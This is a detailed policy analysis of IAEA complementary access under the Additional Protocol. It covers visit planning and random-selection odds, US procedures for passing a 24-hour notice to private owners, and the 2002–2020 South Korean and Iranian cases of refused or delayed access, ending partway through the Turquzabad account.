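Complementary access is also one way for the IAEA to confirm that a closed plant counts as decommissioned. Safeguards continue until it has done so. Inspectors mainly need to see that the essential equipment has gone, and 24 hours' notice is rarely long enough to remove it from a large plant, or to put it back.

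The IAEA can visit research laboratories and factories outside nuclear sites only when it has a question or has found an inconsistency, so the number of these visits depends on what its analysts find in declarations, trade records and satellite images. The same is true of undeclared locations, such as the three in Iran where inspectors took samples. These visits may be a small part of the yearly count, but they are the ones for which the IAEA already has reason to think something may be wrong.

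### How the IAEA chooses

The Protocol bans mechanistic checking. Visiting the buildings on a site in order would also be easy to evade, because the operator would know when inspectors would reach each one. The IAEA instead starts by working out how a particular state could obtain the material for a weapon. Its 2025 report to the General Conference describes how it uses the answer to plan a programme of visits.

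A group of staff from the IAEA's safeguards department follows each state and first maps the possible routes. A state with a research reactor but no plant for separating plutonium, for example, could secretly irradiate uranium in the reactor and then dissolve it in a hidden laboratory with shielded cells. Routine inspections might detect the irradiation, because the reactor is a declared facility, but they would not reach the laboratory.

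The group then estimates how long the route would take. To make the estimates comparable between states, the IAEA has defined a model undeclared plant, with standard times for processing a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. Experts from 13 states and the European Commission helped define the model. A route that takes two years or less counts as near-term, one of two to five years as medium-term, and anything longer as long-term. The IAEA puts more effort into detecting the short routes, especially if they involve separated plutonium, highly enriched uranium or the plants that make them.

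The group uses these priorities to set a target for detecting each step, then decides which measures to use, how often and how intensively. It records these decisions in an approach for the state and draws up a yearly plan. The measures for the reactor would be inspections, cameras and seals, while those for the hidden laboratory would be complementary access and work at headquarters, such as studying satellite images.

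This analysis identifies steps on a route, but someone still has to choose which buildings to visit. The building descriptions in the state's declaration help with that choice. If the concern is a hidden laboratory for separating plutonium, for example, a disused chemistry block with thick walls and its own ventilation is an obvious choice. A visit chosen this way has a purpose that the Protocol allows, and the IAEA can explain it without accusing the state of anything.

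By June 2025 the IAEA had applied the current version of this procedure to 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion and were therefore the states it was most confident about. It was still adapting the method for Protocol states without that conclusion, where it has not yet finished looking for undeclared activities. In many of those states, inspectors follow approaches based on earlier methods.

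The new procedure has not led to a surge in visits either. For almost all the states concerned, the IAEA expected the average number of field activities per year to stay the same or fall. Only a few needed a limited increase. This was partly because the IAEA wanted to stay within its existing budget.

### Random selection

If the IAEA chose where to send inspectors by analysis alone, a state could try to predict its choices. The IAEA consults the national authority when it prepares its approach for a state, and agrees practical arrangements for fieldwork with it in advance. These consultations help visits run smoothly, but the state also learns something about what the IAEA considers important. A government that wanted to hide something could then put it in the building that seemed least likely to interest the IAEA.

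Random selection makes this harder, because even an unremarkable building has some chance of a visit. The IAEA describes better randomisation schemes as key to effective and efficient safeguards, but it is referring to its fieldwork in general and does not explain how chance affects where it uses complementary access.

If the IAEA chose buildings purely at random every month, a state could argue that it was verifying the declaration mechanistically, which the Protocol bans. The objection would be weaker if the IAEA drew only from buildings that could serve a step on one of the routes, or gave those buildings a higher chance of being drawn. The Protocol allows access to places on a site "on a selective basis", and a weighted draw is a form of selection.

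### The chance that inspectors visit a given building

Suppose a research centre has 40 buildings and receives two complementary accesses a year, each to one building. Two a year is more than the average state gets, but plausible for a state with a substantial nuclear programme. If inspectors choose at random from all 40 buildings each time, the chance that a given building is not visited is 39/40 for each access and (39/40)², or about 95%, for the year. Its yearly chance of being visited is therefore about 5%.

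Now suppose the IAEA considers ten of the buildings more suitable for secret work and makes each of them five times as likely to be chosen as each of the other 30. The table compares the two methods.

| Building | Chance at each visit | Within one year | Within two years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any building, equal chances | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 40% |
| One of the ten favoured buildings | 6.25% | 12% | 23% | 72% |
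| One of the other 30 | 1.25% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 22% |

The two-year column matters most for a state on a near-term route, which the IAEA defines as one that takes two years or less. If each of the 40 buildings were equally likely to be inspected, a secret project in one of them would have about a 90% chance of finishing before an inspector arrived. If the state guessed the weights correctly and used a low-priority building, the chance would be 95%. An inspector who did come would also have to recognise the evidence, and the state would have had two hours to move it.

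More visits would raise the odds of inspection only slowly. If each building were equally likely to be chosen, the centre would need 14 complementary accesses a year to give a two-year project even odds of a visit. That is ten times the 2018 average for an entire state. Inspecting several buildings on each visit would be more efficient. If inspectors saw three buildings each time instead of one, two visits a year would give each building about a 14% annual chance of being inspected.

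Random visits are therefore unlikely to catch a project in a particular building, although a 10% risk of exposure may still deter a government. Inspectors do much better when they have a clue about where to look. If a satellite image shows a new cooling unit on the roof of the chemistry block, or an inspector notices fresh cable running towards it, the IAEA can send inspectors there on the next trip, and the odds in the table no longer apply.

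The draw also covers only buildings on the site. A warehouse across the city that the state has never declared can't be drawn, however many visits the IAEA makes. Inspectors can go there only after someone has given the IAEA a reason to ask about it.

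## The United States: passing a 24-hour notice on to private owners

The IAEA sends its notice to a government, but the building may belong to a company, as an AI data centre often would. The government then has 24 hours to reach the owner, obtain a legal right to enter and protect any secrets inside. The United States has set out these steps in a public statute and regulations, so readers can follow a notice almost hour by hour. It is an unusual case because it has nuclear weapons and may keep the IAEA out of any place it considers important to national security.

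### Why the United States accepted the Protocol

The NPT does not oblige the United States to accept inspections. But in 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear facilities to the IAEA, to show that the treaty would not put other countries' industries at a commercial disadvantage. Secretary of State Colin Powell called the offer critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan when he recommended the Protocol to President Bush, in a letter included in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002).

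President Clinton repeated the same bargain in the 1990s when he promised to apply the new measures in the United States. Powell described the American signature in June 1998 as a significant factor in many countries' early decisions to join. He was arguing for ratification, so he had reason to emphasise the signature's influence, but the objections in Committee 24 show that other states cared about equal treatment.

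The United States was slow to implement the Additional Protocol after signing it. Congress passed the implementing act only in December 2006, and the act now forms the U.S. Code chapter *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*. According to the IAEA, the Protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009. Hirsch recounts that in 2004 the United States had proposed making implementation of the Protocol a key standard for judging a country's commitment to the NPT, a standard it did not meet itself for more than four years.

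The American text is nearly identical to the model, except for a national security exclusion in Article 1. This lets the United States withhold information and access if applying the Protocol would expose activities "of direct national security significance". The United States alone decides when this applies. It can leave a place out of its declaration and refuse an IAEA request to visit it. It may also let inspectors in and use managed access to protect national security, a ground for managed access that other states do not have.

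The analysis that accompanied Powell's letter acknowledged that, as a result, the United States would have undeclared nuclear material and activities, some of them at places in its civilian programme, and that the IAEA knew and accepted this. The United States would also use the exclusion to stop inspectors from taking environmental samples at current or former weapons production sites.

Complementary access in the United States therefore cannot show that the country has no undeclared nuclear activities. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, describes the US Protocol's purpose as "very different" from that of the Model Additional Protocol (NTI 2021). Visits are meant to help the IAEA improve the tools and techniques it uses in states without nuclear weapons.

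### From Vienna to the owner

The 24 hours begin when the IAEA notifies the US government. Which agency then becomes responsible depends on the location. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles the companies it licenses, such as power reactor operators, and the Department of Energy handles its own laboratories. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covers locations outside the other agencies' authority, including uranium mines, makers of nuclear equipment, and laboratories that study the fuel cycle without using nuclear material.

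Under the U.S. Code, the government must send the owner, operator, occupant or person in charge a written notice "as soon as possible". If it cannot reach any of them, it may post the notice at the premises. The notice must give the purpose of the visit, the basis for choosing the place, the planned activities, the expected start and length, and the inspectors' names and titles.

The statute does not set a deadline in hours for passing the notice on to the owner. The treaty gives the 24-hour notice period to the state to prepare, so any time officials use before notifying the owner reduces the owner's share. If officials in Washington take three hours, the company has 21 left.

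eCFR's *Complementary Access* (2008), part of the government's online code of regulations, sets out Commerce's procedure. BIS faxes the notice to the company, which has four hours to say whether it consents and whether it wants a government team to help it prepare.

Many companies will have some warning before the fax arrives. Inspectors need a question or inconsistency to resolve before visiting any place under Commerce's rules other than a uranium mine or ore-processing plant. If the IAEA has a question about a maker of centrifuge parts, for example, BIS passes it to the company, which normally has 15 calendar days to reply. The IAEA may skip this step in urgent cases, but the United States has told the agency that it foresees no such cases on American territory. The manufacturer would therefore probably know a couple of weeks before the fax that a visit was possible.

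### The advance team

If a company asks for help, BIS may send an advance team, which can include staff from other agencies. The team deals with practical arrangements and helps the company identify national security information and technology covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the export rules for military goods and know-how. Inspectors must not see either without permission. A firm that makes precision parts for centrifuges might also make parts for missiles, and showing a foreign inspector drawings of the missile parts could count as an export.

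The company remains responsible for pointing out the arms-related technology, whether or not a team comes. The government pays for the team and may not charge the company. The company would presumably pay for its own staff's time.

BIS sends the team only if time and other circumstances permit, and it warns in its rules that availability "may be limited" when the IAEA gives 24 hours' notice. The officials may have to fly to a remote mine overnight, so companies are less likely to get help at short notice. This would be hardest on a small firm that has never hosted an inspection.

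A separate government host team must accompany the inspectors throughout the visit. When the inspectors arrive, the company may brief them for up to an hour on safety, security and the site's layout, so their first look inside may come 25 hours after the notice. The leader of the host team decides whether each request to see an area or an object is consistent with the Protocol.

Congress barred officials from the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace and mine safety agencies from taking part in visits to private premises, presumably to reassure owners that a nuclear visit would not turn into a general inspection of their business. IAEA inspectors have no general right to see financial, pricing, personnel, patent or research data. The U.S. Code exempts any information the government acquires through the Protocol from release under the Freedom of Information Act.

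Agencies can do much of the work before a notice arrives. Under the U.S. Code, each agency with a security interest in a place must examine it before the government declares it to the IAEA, and the President must send Congress the list of places 60 days beforehand. The government must also reassess at least every five years whether visits could expose national security information. *Training program to prepare the U.S. DOE laboratories* describes a course designed in 2008 for the Energy Department's laboratories by specialists from two of them, Brookhaven and Los Alamos, who had experience training IAEA inspectors.

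### If the owner refuses

Under the statute, an owner may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason". The government may then ask a federal judge, or a more junior magistrate judge, for an administrative search warrant, which doesn't require suspicion of a crime. The judge hears only the government's side unless the government asks otherwise, so the owner has no automatic chance to delay the inspection by arguing against the warrant.

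The government must submit a sworn statement that the Protocol is in force, that it covers the location and that the visit stays within the Protocol's limits. The statement must list what the inspectors will search and give the expected times. It must also give one of two reasons for choosing the location. The first is probable cause, based on specific evidence, to believe that the company's required information is wrong or incomplete and that proof of this is at the location. The second is that the location was chosen under a reasonable general plan based on "specific neutral criteria".

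Some legitimate IAEA requests might not easily fit either description. The IAEA may have a question because two declarations do not match, which is weaker than evidence that a particular company misreported something. It may also choose a mine based on its own analysis of the country and not want to explain that analysis to an American court. A weighted random draw would be easier to defend as a neutral plan. The IAEA could strengthen the government's case by giving more detailed reasons, but the owner would then read them in the notice.

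The table shows how the hours might pass if the IAEA gave notice on a Monday morning and the owner let the four hours run out. The one-hour delay in Washington is an assumption.

| Time | Step | Hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | The IAEA notifies the US government | 24 |
| Monday 11:00 | BIS faxes the notice to the owner | 23 |
| Monday 15:00 | The owner has not consented, so BIS seeks a warrant | 19 |
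| Tuesday 10:00 | The inspectors may arrive | 0 |

Only three of the nineteen hours fall within a nine-to-five office day. The law requires the judge to issue the warrant "promptly" once the government has submitted a proper statement, but it does not define "promptly". The procedure can fit within 24 hours if officials start drafting as soon as the IAEA's notice arrives and find a judge that afternoon or evening. If they wait for the owner's answer, or if the judge has doubts about how the IAEA chose the place, the warrant could easily come too late.

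If a warrant for a declared mine came too late, the United States would be in breach unless the national security exclusion applied, because it must provide access to such mines. For a declared manufacturer, it could claim that it was "unable" to provide access and offer an adjacent location or other information instead. An owner's refusal can therefore help a government comply with the treaty without admitting inspectors to the building.

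Once the access is authorised, anyone who wilfully refuses or delays it faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000, and each further day counts as a new violation. Such penalties would hurt a small workshop much more than a large corporation. The law expressly lets owners withhold consent, which suggests that they can demand a warrant without penalty but can be penalised for defying one. The NRC's licensees have less freedom in practice, because its regulations require them to permit complementary access (eCFR) and they need its permission to operate.

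The four-hour consent period cannot fit within two hours' notice. For that case, Congress allowed the government to enter without consent or a warrant, as far as the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches permits. The statute does not specify which entries meet that standard, so an owner could still challenge one in court.

Few private companies are likely to face such an entry. In the United States, a "site" is a facility that has given the IAEA design information under the older safeguards agreement, according to the NRC's *Additional Protocol*. All other places that report are "locations", where the notice is 24 hours.

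### How often this has happened

The IAEA does little inspection work at private American plants. According to the NRC, more than 250 NRC-licensed facilities have been on the list from which the IAEA may choose. The NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* reported in December 2020 that the IAEA had carried out ordinary inspections at only 12 of them since 1980 and had selected none for inspection since 2010. The IAEA selected four plants, possibly including some of those 12, only to report their nuclear material.

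These figures exclude complementary access, and the NRC's account omits the number and locations of such visits. Congress should have better information, because the President must notify it whenever the IAEA reports back on a visit. But without a public count or published timings, there is no good evidence that the steps from fax to warrant can be completed within a day.

### Preparing a room and hiding something in it

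The United States and the IAEA agreed on examples of managed access when they concluded the Protocol. The host may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and switch off devices that display data. It may also restrict the use of the inspectors' instruments to the purpose of the visit and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas.

A company that wanted to conceal a violation would do several of the same things. If an employee carries a box of papers out of an office the evening before an inspection, the box may contain a customer's designs or the only record of an undeclared shipment. Inspectors who find the empty shelf the next day cannot tell which it was.

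The US rules give inspectors some ways to respond. They can examine the records behind the company's reports, and if managed access stops them from achieving their aims, the host team must make every reasonable effort to find another way. But the sections on notice don't require the company to leave the place as it was when the fax arrived. A company can also decline the advance team, and then no official has to see the building before the inspectors do. A rule that let the company cover or lock away sensitive items, but not remove them from the premises, would protect most trade secrets and keep the items there for inspectors to ask about.

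Environmental sampling would help if someone had cleaned a room. Under Commerce's rules, however, BIS will not seek access for sampling until the President reports to Congress that he has decided to permit it. Because the Protocol at first allows inspectors only to take samples at undeclared locations, BIS would not seek even that initial access before the President's report.

The government defends these arrangements mainly as protection for companies. In a statement, a BIS official promised to minimise the burden on companies and universities and to protect their proprietary information (BIS 2008). BIS asked for public comments on its draft rules that July and received them from only one respondent, according to its final rule (BIS 2008). Companies may have found the rules acceptable, or few of them may have expected a visit.

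For the United States, the risk of concealment is also fairly small. The IAEA already knows that the country has undeclared nuclear material, and a private company that hid something would usually be hiding it from its own government too, so the officials on the advance team would have good reason to notice. But if a state without nuclear weapons copied the procedure while running a secret programme, its advance team could reach the building hours before the inspectors, with a lawful reason to put things out of sight.

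## South Korea and Iran, 2002–2004: access refused, then granted

In South Korea and Iran, the IAEA asked to visit places where scientists had done undeclared nuclear work. It had no clear right to enter them at first, so it requested access as a courtesy. Both governments refused, then let inspectors in later. The delays lasted months, so neither case tests a 24-hour notice period, but the IAEA's dated accounts to its Board show what evidence inspectors could still find after a long delay and what had been lost.

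### South Korea's laser laboratory

South Korea signed its Additional Protocol in June 1999 but brought it into force only on 19 February 2004. In the meantime the IAEA became interested in the Laser Technology R&D Centre in Daejeon, which belongs to the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a government body. Finely tuned lasers can enrich uranium by separating uranium-235 from a vapour of the metal. They can also separate isotopes of other metals, such as gadolinium, so a visitor could not tell from the lasers alone what the centre was doing.

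The IAEA asked to visit the centre "as a transparency measure" on 10 December 2002 and 1 April 2003, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). South Korea refused both times. Its government maintained that the laser work used no nuclear material. If that had been true, the safeguards agreement would have given inspectors no ordinary right to go there.

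Inspectors gained access in March 2004, a few weeks after the Protocol entered into force and 15 months after their first request. But South Korea did not let them take environmental samples, arguing that sampling had to wait until it had submitted its first declaration under the Protocol.

The argument had some basis in the text. A site's boundary depends on information from the state, as does any question that would justify access to an undeclared location, and South Korea had not yet provided any information. If this reading is right, a new Protocol gives the IAEA few usable rights of access for up to 180 days, while the state already knows that inspectors are coming.

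The 180 days ran out on 17 August. On 23 August, in connection with its declaration, South Korea told the IAEA that KAERI scientists had enriched uranium in Daejeon in early 2000. They had started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal and produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, far too little for a weapon. The average enrichment was 10.2%, with a peak of 77%.

An IAEA team arrived a week later and began work under both the safeguards agreement and the Protocol. Over three missions, inspectors examined the dismantled equipment, interviewed scientists, took samples and put seals on the main components. The first results showed that the product was enriched to about 10%, as South Korea had declared. But there had been at least ten related experiments between 1993 and 2000, a longer history than the August account had suggested.

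### Why South Korea disclosed the experiments

The new access rights are an obvious explanation for South Korea's disclosure. It refused visits while the IAEA had no right to them, delayed the agency's sampling while it had an argument for doing so, and disclosed the experiments when that argument no longer applied. Samples from the laser equipment would probably have contained uranium.

The government gave a different explanation, saying it had learned of the experiments only in June 2004 because KAERI's president had authorised them without telling it. The president confirmed this and denied any ambition "beyond science", according to POGO's *News Roundup* (2004). If the government's account is true, officials may have found out while gathering information for the declaration. The Protocol would then still have prompted the disclosure, but by making officials ask their scientists what they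 had done rather than through fear of inspectors.

The two earlier refusals make this account harder to believe, since a government that trusted its laboratory could have settled the matter by letting the inspectors in. But the government may have wanted to protect its laser technology or taken advice from KAERI, whose president knew what samples could reveal.

Older evidence had also put South Korea under pressure. In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from hot cells (shielded rooms for handling radioactive material) at a research reactor in Seoul. The IAEA raised the matter in December 1999, but South Korea acknowledged nothing. Further samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and the IAEA asked for an explanation that December. On 31 March 2004 South Korea admitted that scientists had carried out a plutonium separation experiment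 at the Seoul site, which the IAEA dates to April and May 1982.

Those samples came from a declared facility, so the IAEA did not need the Protocol to take them. By the spring of 2004 the South Korean government knew that two particles could expose an experiment 15 years after it had ended, and it could expect a similar discovery in Daejeon. It also had a reputation to protect. Most analysts had assumed that South Korea would follow the rules strictly because it gained so much from a clean record, according to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*. The government might well have preferred volunteering a small violation to being caught in it.

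The August declaration was also incomplete. It left out some of the work to convert uranium into metal, which emerged only through the IAEA's checks. In October, South Korea added a chemical enrichment experiment from 1979–1981, after the IAEA had asked about it based on public information. So the government volunteered the work at the laboratory that inspectors had been trying to sample, but not these other activities. This suggests that pressure from inspectors mattered, although a careless search of old records could also explain the gaps.

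The Protocol probably determined when South Korea disclosed the laser experiments, but South Korea might not have disclosed them at all without the plutonium finding.

Some evidence had disappeared long before these events. South Korea said it had made about 154 kg of natural uranium metal in the 1980s and dismantled the laboratories in 1994. Its records matched its declaration, but the IAEA could not confirm the scale of production because the laboratories no longer existed. The Board ended its discussion of the case on 26 November 2004, when its chair issued a conclusion.

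### The Kalaye Electric workshop

In August 2002 news reports described an underground nuclear plant at Natanz in Iran. The IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked to see it and planned to go in October, but the visit did not take place until February 2003. During that visit the IAEA also asked about the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran. Iran said the workshop had made parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Iran denied having tested centrifuges with nuclear material there or anywhere else.

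A workshop that only makes centrifuge parts is not a nuclear facility under Iran's safeguards agreement, so Iran did not have to declare it. The IAEA therefore based its request to visit and take samples on Iran's stated policy of transparency. Iran replied that it was not obliged to allow such visits until a Protocol was in force. The IAEA reported this to its Board that June in *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the first of several written reports with that title.

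| Date in 2003 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21–22 February | The IAEA asks to visit the workshop and take samples, and Iran declines. |
| March | Inspectors see part of the workshop. Iran keeps one building closed, saying that it is a store and that no keys are available. |
| May | Inspectors see the whole workshop but take no samples. ElBaradei repeats the request for sampling. |
| 10–13 July | The IAEA asks again to take samples, and Iran refuses. |
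| 9–12 August | Inspectors take samples and notice considerable changes to the premises since March. |
| 16 September | The IAEA tells Iran that the samples contained particles of enriched uranium. |
| 21 October | Iran admits in a letter that it tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop. |

All the visits in the table were voluntary. About 24 weeks passed between the first request and the sampling, which is nearly 170 times the Protocol's normal notice period.

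Iran said the building work was turning a store into a laboratory. The IAEA warned in its August 2003 report that the changes might make the samples less accurate. In its November 2004 report, it wrote that Iran had renovated part of the workshop "in order to prevent detection of the use of nuclear material".

The renovation did not remove every particle. Samples from the workshop contained uranium enriched to as much as about 70%. Many particles were enriched to about 36%, and inspectors found these mainly in one room. None of this matched the material Iran had declared. Five weeks after hearing the results, Iran admitted to tests in 1999 and 2002. It later said the tests had used 1.9 kg of uranium gas, whose disappearance it had earlier blamed on leaking valves.

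Most of the particles were probably not traces of those tests. Iran said it had never enriched uranium above 1.2% with centrifuges and that the more highly enriched particles had arrived on imported parts. In its September 2004 report, the IAEA considered it plausible that the highly enriched uranium at the workshop had not been enriched there, but it was still investigating other explanations. The samples had shown that Iran's story was incomplete, but not what had happened in the building.

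Iran faced other pressures besides the particles. After a visit in June, the IAEA's centrifuge experts had concluded that Iran could not have reached the level of development they saw at Natanz without testing centrifuges with uranium gas. In September the Board called on Iran to fully declare its imported enrichment equipment by the end of October.

The main loss was the chance to see the test equipment in its original position. The IAEA wrote that the renovation had interfered with its work for this reason and because inspectors could not take samples around the equipment. The layout might have helped them check how many centrifuges Iran had run together. In early October Iran told inspectors that it had scrapped the workshop's centrifuges, but it had actually stored them elsewhere in Tehran. Inspectors saw them at Natanz on 30–31 October.

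It is unclear how much of this loss the delay caused. In its November 2003 report, the IAEA dated the dismantling of the test facility to the end of 2002, before the agency's first request. A year later, it listed the dismantling of equipment among the steps Iran had taken to conceal its programme between February and October 2003. If the earlier date is right, even immediate access would have come too late for inspectors to see the working equipment, though they could have taken samples before the renovation.

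Iran's false account also limited the IAEA's legal right to inspect the workshop. The IAEA later concluded that the equipment had been suitable for separating uranium isotopes on a pilot scale, so Iran should have declared the workshop as a nuclear facility. Declaring it would have opened it to ordinary inspection. If an Additional Protocol had been in force, the IAEA could have demanded access and samples at 24 hours' notice, although Iran might still have claimed that it could not find the keys.

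Something similar happened at Lashkar Ab'ad, a laser laboratory outside Tehran. In May 2003 the IAEA asked for information about the laboratory, where Iran had enriched uranium a few months earlier. Iran dismantled the equipment that same month and moved it to a store at Karaj. It refused a visit in July, allowed one on 12 August and permitted sampling on 6 October. Inspectors saw the dismantled equipment on 28 October, after Iran had admitted to the programme. The IAEA's account does not give the exact dates in May, so it is unclear whether the request prompted the dismantling.

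### Lavisan-Shian

On 10 November 2003 Iran promised to act in accordance with the Protocol until it entered into force. This allowed the IAEA to carry out complementary access, although the Protocol was not yet binding on Iran. The arrangement worked well at places Iran was willing to show. In 2004 inspectors visited two uranium mines and a processing plant, and the IAEA described the access as timely. But Iran also postponed a series of visits planned for mid-March until mid-April, including some to places connected with a more advanced centrifuge. The Board criticised the postponement, which had delayed some of the sampling.

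Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran linked to the Ministry of Defence, came up at the Board's June 2004 meeting. There were allegations of nuclear work there, and Iran had razed the site after November 2003. The IAEA asked for access on 22 June and visited on 28 June.

The six-day wait made little difference, because inspectors arriving without notice on 22 June would also have found cleared ground. To see the buildings, they would have needed to learn about the site before the demolition.

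The IAEA listed this as a transparency visit, although it carried out complementary access at Esfahan on the same trip. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, offered a possible reason in *IAEA Safeguards* (2008), when writing about Parchin, an Iranian military site where the IAEA had also agreed to a "visit". The Protocol at first allows only sampling at an undeclared location, so inspectors could do more on a voluntary visit if the state agreed to let them look around.

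Iran said that Lavisan-Shian had housed a Physics Research Centre, founded in 1989 to prepare for nuclear attacks and accidents and to advise the ministry. It listed eleven activities but withheld a list of equipment for security reasons, and it said there had been no nuclear material that it had to declare. It said it had cleared the site because it had to return the land to the city after a dispute with the ministry, and it provided supporting documents. Inspectors took samples at the site, from two machines that measure radioactivity in the human body, and from a trailer that had held one of them. The IAEA was still analysing the samples on 1 September.

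Demolition does not destroy uranium particles, but it removes the floors, walls and ventilation ducts where they collect. Removing the soil would also take away much of what had fallen outside. A positive sample could still have shown that someone had handled nuclear material at the site, but probably not in which room or for what purpose. A negative sample would have meant little, because the ground could be clean whether the site had held ordinary offices, a laboratory that was later thoroughly cleared, or weapons research that used no nuclear material.

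The remaining evidence was mostly documents and witnesses. The centre had tried to buy equipment that could be used in uranium enrichment and conversion, and the IAEA wanted to interview two officials about the attempts. According to Goldschmidt, the IAEA had still not been able to interview one of the two officials in May 2008.

These two Iranian sites show that what a state does with a delay matters more than how long it lasts. At Kalaye Electric, inspectors still found enough particles to challenge Iran's account after months of delay and a renovation, because the building was still standing. At Lavisan-Shian, Iran destroyed much of what inspectors could have examined. A state could hardly raze and clear a site in 24 hours, but it might well move a few centrifuges.

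### Goldschmidt's case for wider powers

Goldschmidt argued that the Protocol is too weak for a state that has already broken its safeguards obligations and is not cooperating fully. He complained mainly that it sets no time limit for the state to provide access. He also objected to the rule that the IAEA must take samples first at undeclared locations, since the results can take months and many steps towards a weapon involve no nuclear material. The Protocol also gives the IAEA no clear right to interview people or examine original documents.

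He proposed a Temporary Complementary Protocol to fill these gaps. It would require the state to provide access and answer questions within 24 hours, which would turn the minimum notice into a deadline. Inspectors could look around, take photographs, record interviews and examine original records at any relevant location, including military sites under managed access. The extra powers would end when the Board confirmed that the outstanding questions were resolved.

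The UN Security Council would make this binding. It would first adopt a general resolution covering any state the IAEA reported for non-compliance. If the IAEA then asked for the wider powers in a particular case, the Council would adopt a second resolution imposing them. A state that continued to resist would first have to suspend enrichment and similar work, and would later lose all military cooperation with other countries.

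Goldschmidt took several of his examples from Iran, but most of the delays in 2002 and 2003 happened before Iran agreed to apply any Protocol. They show how little the IAEA could do without one, but are weaker evidence of whether a Protocol in force would have been enough. Parchin is a better example. The IAEA identified four areas of interest there, and Iran let it choose one and visit five buildings. Disputes over access and undeclared nuclear material in Iran were still going on when the IAEA published *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

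The proposal might also take effect too late. The Board declared Iran non-compliant only in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Goldschmidt thought that, with his resolution in place, the Board would most likely have reported Iran in November 2003. By that date, Iran had already renovated the Kalaye workshop. The new powers could have helped at Lavisan-Shian, which Iran razed later, but only if someone had told the IAEA about the site in time.

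Iran's government has objected to this kind of reasoning in general, arguing that public reports about a site do not entitle the IAEA to demand access beyond what a state has agreed to. Goldschmidt answered that the IAEA's Statute already provides for access "at all times to all places and data and to any person", and that a safeguards agreement cannot override it. But he acknowledged that IAEA staff had not felt able to use that power. A binding resolution would give them a firmer legal basis, though they might still hesitate to confront a government.

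The Security Council is a larger obstacle. Goldschmidt recognised that states that break the rules hope one of the five permanent members will veto any serious penalty. His general resolution was meant to settle the response in advance, but the Council would still have to vote on a specific resolution in each case, which a permanent member could veto.

Automatic consequences could also make the Board slower to find a state in non-compliance. Goldschmidt expected the opposite, because Iran could no longer have bargained over full cooperation. His proposal also allowed for leniency, since the wider powers would apply only if the IAEA asked for them. But a Board member that wanted to keep negotiating would still have a reason to oppose the finding, because it could no longer be sure of the consequences.

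## Iran, 2018–2026: Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan

From January 2016 until February 2021, Iran provisionally applied its Additional Protocol, which gave the IAEA the right of access it had lacked at the Kalaye Electric workshop in 2003. The IAEA used complementary access at three undeclared locations. Turquzabad was an open-air store in Tehran, Varamin was a site where the IAEA believes Iran had processed uranium ore, and Marivan was a former explosives test ground near Abadeh. Inspectors found uranium particles at all three, even though buildings, containers or topsoil were already gone from each site when they arrived.

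The IAEA's *与伊朗伊斯兰共和国缔结的《不扩散核武器条约》相关保障协定* (2025), the Chinese edition of an assessment requested by the Board, gives the fullest set of dates. The dates of the two notices come from a report the IAEA sent to its Board in March 2020.

| | Turquzabad | Varamin | Marivan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place first comes up | September 2018, in public reports | August 2019, in an IAEA letter | 17 July 2019, when the IAEA asks Iran to stop demolition |
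| IAEA's first question about nuclear material | January 2019 | August 2019 | August 2019 |
| Notice of access | Date not given | 26 January 2020 | 27 January 2020 |
| Access requested for | Date not given | 28 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 |
| Inspectors take samples | 22 February 2019 | 28 September 2020 | 27 August 2020 |
| Days from notice to sampling | Unknown | 246 | 213 |
| Signs of cleaning | July 2018 to February 2019 | January to May 2004 | Support area: July to December 2019. Bunker: December 2020 to January 2021 |

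### Turquzabad

Public reports in September 2018 alleged that Iran kept nuclear material and equipment at Turquzabad. The IAEA could not confirm the allegations at first, so it did not raise them with Iran. It monitored the site through commercial satellite images, which showed scraping and landscaping of the ground from early November.

In January 2019 the IAEA asked Iran whether it had used or stored nuclear material at Turquzabad, and Iran said it had not. In February the IAEA asked about shipping containers that had come and gone between 2010 and 2018, others that had been dismantled in late 2018, and recent earthworks that looked like cleaning. Inspectors entered on 22 February, 148 days after the site was publicised on 27 September 2018. There is no sign that Iran refused them access.

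Iran later said the earthworks were minor changes a tenant had made to the land at the landlord's request before handing it back. It gave this explanation in its reply to the 2025 assessment, published in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

The samples contained particles of processed natural uranium. Their composition suggested they came from conversion, the chemical steps that turn ore concentrate into forms suitable for enrichment. Further analysis found low-enriched particles containing up to 18% uranium-235, and traces of uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors. The IAEA has no assessment of where the enriched particles came from.

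Iran first suggested that Turquzabad was a scrapyard that might have received equipment from its declared facilities, including a used item sold by a uranium plant at Bandar Abbas. The IAEA checked this at the facilities concerned and rejected the explanation because the particles from Turquzabad lacked a key impurity common at Bandar Abbas.

In March 2022 Iran said that it had ruled out everything except sabotage. Inspectors had noticed an unusual number of security cameras at a warehouse there in 2019, so the IAEA asked whether the cameras had recorded any saboteurs. Iran replied that they were installed only after the publicity of September 2018. The IAEA said that earlier photographs, some from Iranian media, showed the cameras, but Iran disputes this. In May 2025 Iran presented official documents, material from Western media and printouts of two emails, and claimed that they exposed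 a network of saboteurs. The IAEA considered the claim unsubstantiated.

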